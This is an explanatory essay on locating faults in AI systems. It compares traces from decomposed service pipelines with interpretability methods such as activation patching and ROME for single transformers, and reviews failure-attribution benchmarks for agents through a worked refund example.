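# Locating faults inside a single AI model compared with splitting the system into separate services

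## Why it matters where in an AI system a failure began

Fault localization means finding which part of a system caused a wrong result. Engineers have long done this for circuits and computer programs. It is harder in AI because the most capable systems rely on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training rather than steps written by a programmer. When such a system gives a wrong answer, the people who run it want to fix the cause and know what other wrong answers it will produce. To make this possible, they can build the system from separate components and record what passes between them, or they can keep a single large network and examine the computation inside it using interpretability techniques.

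Suppose a shop uses AI to settle refund requests, and a customer returns a $90 jacket after 40 days. The shop's current policy gives a full refund within 30 days and half after that, so the customer should get $45, but the system pays $90.

In one version of the system, three components handle the request in turn. A retriever finds a refund policy in the shop's documents, a policy checker compares it with the order and makes a ruling, and a calculator works out the sum from that ruling. The log shows that the retriever returned last year's policy, which allowed 60 days. The checker compared 40 days with 60 and ruled for a full refund, and the calculator returned $90. An engineer substitutes the current policy, reruns the checker and calculator, and gets $45.

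In the other version, one network receives the customer's message, the order record and both years' policies as text, computes intermediate results that are only numbers, and returns "$90".

From here on, a failure means an output or action that is wrong by a stated standard, which in this case is the current policy. A fault is the part or step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and localization means identifying that part or step. The calculator produced the wrong sum but was not at fault, because $90 was correct for the ruling it received. The fault was in the retriever. Even in this easy case, the definition allows more than one answer, because an engineer could also have prevented the failure by making the checker reject out-of-date policies.

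The three-component version is an example of service decomposition. Its interfaces are the defined points where one component passes data to the next, and an execution trace is the log of what each component received, did and returned. The single network is a monolithic model. It does the whole task, and its designers set no internal boundaries between parts of the task.

### Comprehensive AI Services

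Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, bases a general picture of advanced AI on splitting it into services. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, a pool of services each perform a bounded task for a client, either a person or another service. He proposed it as an alternative to a picture then common in AI safety, of one superhuman agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals in the world. His recurring example is machine translation, where the task ends once the service has translated the text. Broad services call on narrower ones. One of the services is developing new services, so the pool can grow to cover any task without any member having to be a general agent.

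Most of his case is about the dangers of such agents, but part of it is about how much of a system people can see. He accepts that the products of deep learning are opaque, and he thinks it would be unwise to plan on their becoming transparent. But he argues that "component-level opacity is compatible with effective system-level transparency". Designers decide what information each component receives, how much computing power it has, what it retains between tasks and which other components it exchanges data with. They can also monitor the data flowing between components, even when they do not understand how those components work internally.

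Splitting an AI system into services follows ordinary software engineering, where functions and interfaces define the architecture, and where splitting large functions into smaller ones has kept big systems understandable and maintainable. Engineers can test a vision component separately and reuse it elsewhere once they trust it. Drexler contrasts this with end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from input to result. The parts of such a network do not correspond to the tasks it performs, so its developers may be unable to find a particular skill, isolate it and test it.

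All this is about understanding, testing and monitoring. He comes close to diagnosis when he suggests watching which services a system calls on. A food-production system would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to services for synthesising neurotoxins might set off a warning. He adds that such insight could help with debugging. An operator would learn from such a warning that a run had gone astray, and roughly when, but not which component held the fault.

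According to the same report, if *N* copies of an AI agent are in use and the developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any one copy meets a given error is at most 1/*N*. With 10,000 copies of the refund system, one customer gets the wrong refund, and the developers repair the other 9,999 copies before they make the same error. But the bound holds only if the developers correct the cause, so they need to know where the failure began. A rule that caps refunds on jackets corrects only a symptom, and the system will make the same error when a customer returns a pair of boots late. The bound favours pipelines or monolithic models only to the extent that causes are easier to find in one than in the other.

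### The argument about attribution

Another argument for decomposition is that it makes AI systems safer, because people can improve a system's safety over time only if they can trace its failures to their causes. The execution trace of a decomposed system shows where an error entered, whereas a monolithic model has no such trace, so its faults stay unattributed.

Interpretability researchers dispute the claim that a monolithic model leaves no good trace of a failure. They can record every number the network computes during a failed run, change any of them, and see the effect on the answer. In their view, this record is a good trace, though people are still learning to interpret it.

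Experiments are needed to show how often people or programs can identify the right component from a decomposed system's trace, and there may not always be a right component to identify. Drexler himself expects unintended and perverse interactions among services to be routine. Suppose the shop specified that the retriever should return the most relevant policy and that the checker should apply whatever policy it receives, and both did so. The fault then lies in how the two specifications fit together, and an engineer who inspects either component alone will find nothing wrong with it.

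An interface gives an investigator a record of what passed between two parts and a standard for judging each of them. An engineer can look at "40 days, limit 60 days, full refund" and see that the checker did its job. Inside a monolithic model, an investigator can print out the thousands of numbers that one part of the network passed to another, but has no specification to check them against. Much of interpretability is an attempt to supply one by working out what a part does, and so what would count as a fault in it.

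Drexler, who advocates separate services, gives some reason to think the attempt can succeed. He argues that developers who build a complex task into one black box reproduce the task's structure inside it and merely hide its organisation. He cites a translation network in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small "experts" from a pool of thousands. Nobody assigned the experts their specialities, but during training they came to divide the work by grammar and meaning. He also calls these specialities peculiar, so the refund model may not contain a distinct retriever, checker and calculator.

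In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that AI systems built from separate services can compete, even though building this way would avoid the problem. He argues that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of the services model in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote the essay. He accepts that advanced AI may turn out to be modular. But he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and what passes between modules, because he thinks systems that learn these things freely will perform better. He adds that the services model cannot drop this requirement, because if a service only had to do some kind of useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would count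 as one.

When components exchange data in a form they learned in training, the trace may be as hard to read as the inside of a network, so splitting the system may not make a fault easier to locate. Each component can also be hard to read internally. If the shop's policy checker is a large language model, a trace that identifies the checker as the source of a fault still doesn't show where the fault lies among its many billions of weights.

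### What is inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network with a regular and fairly simple structure. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "refund" is probably one token and a long order number is probably several. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model.

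Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes weights that sum to one for that token and every earlier one, then uses them to average information from those positions. In the refund case, a head might carry "40 days" from the order record to the place where the answer begins. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the refund case, the MLP could compare 40 with 30.

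Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector and do not overwrite it. Leaving aside some rescaling, and writing *r* for the vector at one token, a layer does this:

*r*′ = *r* + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

*r*″ = *r*′ + MLP(*r*′)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final token by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The probability of token *i*, whose logit is *z*ᵢ, is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. If "90" has a logit 2 higher than "45", the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a wrong token early in an answer becomes part of the input for everything after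 it.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers in the network's matrices, stay fixed after training. Anyone who has the weights can record all the activations of a failed run. A shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't, though it can keep a trace of its own pipeline. The difficulty is the number of activations. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers. Over a 1,000-token request, they produce 5.2 million output vectors, compared with three entries in the pipeline's trace.

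Because the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can estimate how much each head and each MLP layer contributed directly to the logit for "90". This estimate leaves out indirect effects, which may be larger. For example, a head in layer 10 can add almost nothing directly to the final logit and still supply the "60" that the MLP in layer 50 depends on.

### Four places a fault may lie

The monolithic model's "$90" may come from the input, the computation on that input, the weights, or the training data that shaped the weights.

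If the order record gave the wrong delivery date, or the shop had supplied only last year's policy, the fault would be in the input. The network might have worked perfectly, and correcting the text would fix the failure.

Suppose instead that the text is correct and includes both policies, clearly dated, but an attention head brings in the 60-day limit from the older one. The fault is then a wrong step in the computation for that particular run, and a customer who worded the same request differently might get the right refund.

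Faults in the weights are harder to isolate, because the weights and the input together determine every activation, so the weights contribute in some sense to every failure. An investigator can instead ask how widely the failure occurs. If the model applies a 60-day limit even when the current policy is the only one in the text, something in the weights is overriding the text. Changing the activations in one run would correct that refund but leave the next customer's wrong.

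The model's weights were learned from training data, which may include thousands of old customer-service conversations from when 60 days was correct. An engineer can edit the current model's weights, but the next model trained on those conversations will have the same fault. Drexler's work offers a way to rule out some origins, because information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs unless the system can infer it. If no 60-day rule appears in the training data or the request, the model did not recall one, and the investigator should look for another origin, such as a computation that ignores the time limit.

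A failure in a trained component of a pipeline can begin in any of the same four places. Tracing a failure to the policy checker identifies which network went wrong, but not whether the remedy is a better prompt or a new set of training examples.

### Four tests of a localization

Every method produces a claim that the fault lies at some site, such as a component, a head, a set of weights or a document. An investigator can test that claim with four questions. For the numerical part, let *d* be the logit of "45" minus the logit of "90", where each number is a single token. Suppose *d* is −2 in the failed run and +3 in a comparison run where the model gets the refund right.

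1. Does changing the named site remove the failure? It is not enough that the site contains relevant information. Drexler describes training a second network to extract a given kind of information from a model's internal representations; if the extraction works, the information is there. But the number 60 may be present at a site that has no influence on the answer. The investigator has to change the site and see whether "$90" becomes "$45".

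2. Does the change leave other behaviour alone? An alteration that halves every refund repairs this one and cheats the customer who returned a jacket after ten days. In the pipeline, an engineer who replaces the retriever with a fixed copy of the current refund policy puts refunds right and breaks every question about warranties. A change with such side effects has probably hit a site that is too large, or one that does several jobs.

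3. Does the site account for most of the effect? A natural measure is the share of the gap between the failed run and the good run that the change closes. If it moves *d* from −2 to +2, it closes 4 of the 5 units, or 80%. This can come apart from the first test. In a closer case, with *d* at −0.2 in the failed run and +3.8 in the good one, a change that brings *d* to +0.2 turns the wrong answer into the right one and closes only 10% of the gap. The rest of the cause is somewhere else, and a slightly different request may bring the failure back.

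4. Could a different site explain the failure equally well? In the pipeline an engineer can replace the retriever's document, the checker's ruling or the calculator's sum, and will get $45 each time. The specifications break the tie, since the retriever was the earliest component to return something wrong for the input it had. In a network, the head that carries the "60", the MLP layer that makes the comparison and a later head that carries the result forward might all pass the first test, with no specification to choose between them. An investigator therefore has to try rival sites, including some picked at random, and report how well they do. The opposite error is also possible. If two heads each carry the "60", changing either one alone may leave the answer at $90, and an investigator who tests them one at a time will wrongly clear both.

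## What recorded exchanges between components reveal

An engineer could trace the jacket refund to its source by reading three log entries and rerunning two components. Systems built from language models produce longer logs, written mostly in prose, and researchers have begun to measure how reliably people and programs can use these logs to find faults. Most of this work concerns agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses an action, such as a web search or a database query, and then uses the result to choose the next one. Several agents with different roles may share a task. They are less strictly defined than Drexler's services, because they usually exchange free text and few have an exact specification, but they do pass recorded messages across defined interfaces.

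### From a log to a decisive step

A useful log contains what each component received as well as what it returned. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such logs for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* by placing a small program between each system they studied and the language model it called. The program copied every request and reply. Each step in their logs has a number, the name of the acting component, its full input and its output. For a tool call, the log also includes the tool's name, arguments, result and status. A header contains the task, the components' prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code.

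A shortened trace of the jacket refund would look like this:

| Step | Component | Received | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retriever | A request for the refund policy | Last year's policy: full refund within 60 days |
| 2 | Policy checker | Its instructions, that policy, and the order: $90, returned after 40 days | "Full refund" |
| 3 | Calculator | "Full refund", $90 | $90 |

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable, and they hold the component that acted at that step responsible. In symbols, if *T*₁…ₜ is the run up to and including step *t*, then

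*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which every valid continuation of *T*₁…ₜ ends in failure.

To apply this, an engineer goes through the trace in order and asks after each step whether the rest of the system could still have produced $45. After step 1, the answer depends on the checker's instructions. If they tell it to confirm that the policy is current, the system can still recover from the retriever's mistake, so step 1 is not decisive. The failure becomes inevitable at step 2, when the checker accepts the old policy and the calculator cannot reject it, so the checker is responsible. But if the instructions tell the checker only to apply whatever policy it receives, no later component was meant to catch the mistake, and step 1 is decisive.

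The argument for blaming the checker for the retriever's mistake is that designers who add a checker expect some bad inputs and rely on it to stop them. When it misses one, it has failed, and repairing it also protects the system against other outdated documents.

Another common definition, used in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), places the fault at the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. If the retriever had returned the current policy, the refund would have been $45, so this definition places the fault in the retriever, whatever the checker's instructions were. The two definitions give different answers whenever a later component has a duty to check earlier work. This will happen often, because verifiers are a standard way to make a divided system safer. Two engineers with the same complete log can therefore name different components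 and both be right by a published definition.

Randomness makes the inevitability rule harder to apply. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so a checker with no instruction to look at dates might still flag the policy as old. Read literally, the rule would therefore rarely make any step before the refund decisive. People who label traces have to go by what each component was supposed to do, which is stated in the prompts and design documents, not in the outputs.

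### How often models name the right place

Who&When (2025), the benchmark that started this line of work, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Some runs come from a hand-built team of agents and the others from teams that a program assembled for each task. The best of the original methods identified the decisive step in 8.8% of the hand-built team's failures and 25.5% of the others. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published scores have since reached 28% and 52%.

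Who&When's logs contain only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer could not reliably find the fault from the log. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant (April 2026), contains full traces of 220 failed runs from three systems. In Captain-Agent, a controlling model assembles a team for each task. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a fixed group of specialists. SWE-Agent is a single model with tools for repairing software, so its "components" are functions such as planning and tool use.

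Three experienced developers labelled the runs. Before they discussed any cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed.

The main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could look up any step in the trace, and it also had the task's correct answer or test result. It named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, these fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Newer models in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, were in the same leading group as GPT-4o. Hiding parts of the trace had a large effect:

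| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and re-execution | 67% | 33% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% improvement in step accuracy, from about 17% to 30%. The jacket case shows why inputs matter so much. An engineer who sees only the outputs can tell that the checker ruled "Full refund", but not whether anyone had told it to check the policy's date. The reported improvement is good evidence for one part of Drexler's argument, since designers of a divided system can decide to record everything that crosses an interface.

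Re-execution helped less than one might expect. The model proposed up to three suspect steps and described what a correct output at each would have been. The researchers' program then reran the system to a suspect step, altered the component's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake, and observed the next three steps. It did not run the task to the end, because Chen and colleagues had found that many failures came from the design of the whole system and that the task often still failed after a step was corrected. If so, many of these failures have no single step that counts as a fault in the sense used here, which is a step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

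Early mistakes are especially hard to find. Chen and colleagues divided Magentic-One's decisive steps into thirds, and accuracy in finding them was 8% for the early third, 19% for the middle and 52% for the late. A bad plan can look reasonable until a later step that depends on it fails, whereas a late mistake often leaves an error message or a contradiction nearby.

Faults are harder to locate in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 human-labelled failed runs, in which a median of 48 further steps followed the faulty one. Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact faulty step in 13.2% of runs. The paper's own method, which organises the candidate records and the instructions that components gave each other when handing over work, found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%.

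These scores are well above guessing, which would be right 4% of the time in a run of 25 steps, but well below what the argument for decomposition seems to require. With a full trace, a model can usually name the component at fault, so a developer knows whose prompt or code to look at. It can less often identify which of that component's many actions went wrong.

### Errors that researchers insert

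One way to avoid arguments about labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (July 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs made this way from 26 benchmarks. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue. The location of the error is therefore known, and no annotator has to judge it.

Unfortunately, an inserted error can look different from the steps around it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its own words alone. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. In 3,276 runs of a second agent, it picked the faulty step 95.2% of the time using only the agent's written reasoning. The text-game runs also had an even cruder clue, since the agent's reasoning text stopped at the inserted error in 310 of them.

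General-purpose models did not seem to rely on that clue. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59% of the errors in the text-game runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Models they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7% on the original runs, but lost between 31 and 99 points after the same change. A developer who chose a fault-finder by its benchmark score would have picked one of the fine-tuned models, which had largely learned to find where the text ended.

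Xu and Gao also compared inserted errors with natural ones on another benchmark, AFTraj. A word-based classifier located 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two types of error arose in different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, I would not expect a method's score on inserted errors to hold for the errors a deployed system makes on its own.

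### Failures with no single right answer

Naagarajan and Streif tested how accurately one can locate a failure without reading the trace. They recorded agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test with airline and retail tasks, and labelled the decisive step in each failed run. On three groups of these runs, always choosing the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Every method they tried that read the trace scored lower.

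The shortcut works much less well on Who&When, where the best fixed position was right only 12% of the time in one part of the benchmark and 16% in the other. The high figures come from runs in which the agent gave up. Suppose a refund agent looks up the order and the right policy, then tells the customer that a colleague will be in touch. Nothing in the log is false, and the agent could have paid the $45 at any point before it stopped. No step in such a run made failure inevitable, so Naagarajan and Streif used the point where the agent gave up as the label, which is nearly always at or near the end.

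They also measured how common these runs are by checking each failed run for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change, and on those, always naming the last step did little better than chance. With the same agent, the share was 2.3% on retail tasks and 36.4% on airline tasks, and with a different agent on telecom tasks it was 87.4%. The shortcut is therefore mainly a fault in how the benchmark assigns labels. But the reason for it is a problem for anyone who expects a trace to show where an error entered, because in some systems most failures come from actions that no component took.

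Even when something went wrong at a definite point, experts may disagree about where. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three specialists reviewed 289 runs and separately marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. The paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all the answers and the reasons for them. Some disagreements reflect different ideas of a good plan. For example, one expert thinks the system should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it started by writing code.

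The tasks were different, which may be why agreement looks much worse here than on TraceElephant. TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step, under a shared rule about who was responsible for what, while MP-Bench's could mark as many as they liked, with no guidance on what a correct run would look like. Some of the steps that only one expert marked may be mistakes that the other two overlooked, so the 56.1% may overstate real differences of opinion.

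In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at diagnosing failures from recorded exchanges than earlier benchmarks implied. They asked each model for several diagnoses, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this with the experts' ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on automatically assembled teams, where guessing scored 0.31. These scores show real skill, but at an easier task than identifying which step to change. A model gets credit for placing several plausible steps near the top of a list, which would help a developer decide what to read first.

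The disagreement is partly due to missing specifications. Nobody can settle whether a research agent should have searched before writing code unless its designers decided this beforehand.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Researchers can test a diagnosis by counterfactual replay, rather than checking whether it matches an expert's label. They restore a run to an earlier state, change one step and let the run continue. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turned this method into a benchmark. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they read policies, look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A program checks the final state exactly, including whether refunds are correct to the cent.

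A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole failed run and knows that it failed but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The benchmark's program restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action, shows the agent the result and leaves it to finish alone. The diagnoser cannot send the agent any advice. Canale and Soulis call the resulting score causal repair:

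*ρ*(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

Here *t* is the chosen step, *a*′ is the replacement action and *a*ₜ is the agent's original action. *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the *j*-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *k* is 5. The second term is a placebo that repeats the original action at the same step and lets the agent continue, to measure how often the agent would have recovered by itself. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, and the score fell to about zero only after they subtracted the placebo term.

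In one case, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven diagnosers rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, against one in five with the placebo, for a score of +80 points. Two others went back to step 34 and looked up an order that the agent needed, which gave three successes against none, or +60. Another changed the refund amount at step 42, one step before the most popular choice. All five of its continuations failed, whereas the agent succeeded three times in five when left alone from that step, for a score of −60.

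The benchmark has 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that were hard to escape by luck. In each one, the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when they replayed its own action at an early checkpoint. Of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7 scored highest at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the order is not a reliable ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 15.2 points higher, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

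Canale and Soulis quote the 67–96% figure for the last-step rule as though it held for existing benchmarks in general. Their own experiment more usefully shows that a diagnoser gains something by finding the right step. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step of every run but let it choose the action, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

The step that causal repair identifies may not be where the failure began. Suppose an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. A diagnoser can make the agent read the policy or simply pay the right amount, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that either repair earns full credit. A diagnoser that is good at the task could therefore score well by doing the decisive part itself, with little idea why the agent got it wrong, and the developer would not learn how to prevent the next error. A successful repair is strong evidence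 that a change at that step removes the failure, but weak evidence that the fault lay there. The runs also come from single agents using tools, so the scores measure how well models find a step and are of little use in choosing between services.

Replay depends on restoring the earlier state completely. As Chen and colleagues point out, conventional methods for finding software faults assume largely deterministic components, which language models are not. But ordinary software can also make a replay diverge from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one using fixed rules instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the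 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the random-number generator's position, and including it removed every divergence.

The final pass-or-fail result was the same in every case, so this gap would not have changed a score. Engineers should still compare a restored run with the original, because comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the gap. ReplayRCA avoids the problem by using a deterministic shop and checking that every earlier observation matches the original byte for byte. A live service that depends on websites, other customers and a rented model may not guarantee such a match.

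### Failures that need two repairs

The methods so far change one step at a time, which can fail when two steps are wrong. Suppose the shop adds a component that looks up delivery dates. For the jacket, the retriever returns last year's 60-day policy, and the new component reports 20 days since delivery when the true figure is 40. If an engineer corrects only the policy, the checker compares 20 days with 30, and if she corrects only the date, it compares 40 days with 60, so it allows a full refund either way. She gets $45 only by correcting both. The same problem arises when two attention heads each carry the "60".

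In the opposite case, a checker should have rejected the old policy but did not. Correcting either the retriever or the checker is enough, so a method that reports only one faulty component will hide one of the options. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting every minimal repair, which is a set of changes that makes the run succeed when all of them are made but not when only some are. The paper's term for the full collection is the minimal repair family. In the first case, the family contains one repair, {retriever, date lookup}, and in the second it contains two, {retriever} and {checker}.

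Finding the whole family takes many replays. A run with 60 steps has 1,770 pairs of steps to test, and randomness may require repeating each test. Li and colleagues use a graph of which messages depended on which to reduce the number of replays. They discard messages that could not have affected the result, try each remaining message alone, and then try pairs from different agents when neither message influenced the other and both fed into a later step. On 90 small artificial workflows, this method found the complete family every time with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for trying every message and every pair. It also succeeded on all 24 cases in a trial with four agents built on a small language model. Changing one message at a time found none of the joint repairs in either test.

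These conditions are favourable because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and had a correct version of every message to substitute. A developer would have to work out what the message should have contained. The method also does not cover pairs in which one faulty message influenced the other, and it needs an accurate graph of dependencies. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the dependencies, the share of families the method recovered exactly fell from 100% to 55.2%. Explicit interfaces help with this because a system's designers can log which output went to which component.

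It is unclear how often real failures need two repairs. In ReplayRCA, 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any of the 13 models, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes. But the result would be the same if a single action could repair the failure and no model proposed it.

### Adding activations to the trace

A developer can record what happens inside the agents as well as what passes between them. Naagarajan and Streif saved the agent's activations just before each action and measured how far they were from the average in successful runs. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, this measure gave the failed run the higher score 78.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the length of the transcript and 55.1% for a comparison of its text with that of successful runs. So the activations contained signs of failure that the written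 record mostly lacked. Choosing the step with the most unusual activations worked less well, matching the labelled step in between 12% and 53% of runs on the three groups where the last-step rule did so well. Most of those labels mark only where the agent gave up, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the method.

Jin and colleagues give the finished trace to a separate language model and examine that model's activations as it processes each step. The raw activations at the faulty step looked much like those at other steps. A second network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, identified the faulty step more often than any earlier method they compared, by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. But these activations come from the model that reads the trace, so to learn why the policy checker accepted an old policy, an investigator would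 have to examine the checker's own activations.

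## Causal tracing and activation patching

To find out why the refund checker accepted an old policy, an investigator can use activation patching, which is like counterfactual replay of a pipeline but inside the network. The investigator replaces one part's activations in the failed run with activations from another run, then lets the computation continue. This is easier than replaying a pipeline in one respect, because chance affects only which token the program picks, and the logits for the next token are essentially the same every time. But a head or an MLP layer has no specification, so the investigator needs a run in which the model gets the answer right as a standard.

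### Three runs and a recovery score

The single network reads both of the shop's refund policies and returns "$90". For the clean run, the investigator changes "60 days" to "30 days" in last year's policy, which keeps the number of tokens the same, and records every activation as the model answers "$45". For the corrupted run, she restores the original text, and the model answers "$90" again. For the patched run, she keeps the original text but overwrites the activations at one site, such as the output of one attention head at the final token, with those from the clean run. Every later layer then uses the patched activations. She repeats the patched run for each site she wants to test.

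The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

*R* = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the earlier example, *d*, the logit of "45" minus the logit of "90", is +3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching a head in layer 40 brings *d* to +1, then *R* = (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. If patching a head in layer 10 brings it only to −1.5, then *R* = 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. A score of 0 means the patch left *d* unchanged, and 1 means it restored *d* to its clean value. The scores of different sites need not add up to 1. A head that carries the "60" and the MLP layer that uses it lie on the same path, so patching either one can close most of the gap between the two runs.

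### How the comparison and the measure change the result

Patching can detect a site only if its activations differ between the two runs. With the clean run above, it finds the sites that carry or use the old policy's number. Suppose the investigator instead keeps the "60" and changes one word in the old policy's heading to make it "expired policy", and this also makes the model answer "$45". A head that only carries the number now produces the same output in both runs, so copying that output changes nothing and the head scores 0. The high scores go to sites that carry or use the policy's status. The two experiments locate the same failure at different sites because they vary different information, and both results are correct.

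Researchers can also corrupt an input by adding random noise to the vectors for some of its tokens. This saves them from writing a matching text, but it erases everything those tokens convey and can put the network into a state that no real text would produce.

The measure matters as much as the comparison. Suppose the corrupted run had been further from the right answer, with *d* at −8, and a patch brings it to −2. For simplicity, assume that "45" and "90" are the only tokens with any real chance:

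| Measure | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −8 | −2 | +3 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "45" | 0.03% | 11.9% | 95.3% | 0.12 |
| Most likely answer | $90 | $90 | $45 | 0 |

An investigator using the logit difference would report that the site accounts for over half of the failure, while one using the most likely answer would report no effect. The logit difference is better for finding parts that contribute because it measures partial progress, but only the answer shows whether changing a part would have prevented the failure.

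### Where facts are recalled and where they can be edited

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the noise method, which they called causal tracing, to study where a language model recalls facts. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the subject tokens, "The Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely, and then restored clean activations one site at a time.

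Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring MLP and attention outputs separately at that token had peak effects of 6.6 and 1.6 points, respectively. The researchers also restored an early state while holding the later MLP layers at their corrupted outputs. The early state then lost its effect, but holding attention in the same way caused no similar loss. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

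They then tried to change a fact at that place. Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix *W* in an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. Here the key *k* is the activation pattern for the subject, and the value *v* is a vector chosen to make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". The edit is

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the other keys so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. This seemed to strongly confirm that the tracing had found where the model stored the facts.

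*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the traced location of a particular fact predicted where editing that fact would work. The tests used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall, and the same recovery score as above, measured on probabilities. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing score and editing success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. The switch from GPT-2 XL to GPT-J does not explain the result, because *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had traced GPT-J and found a pattern similar to GPT-2 XL's.

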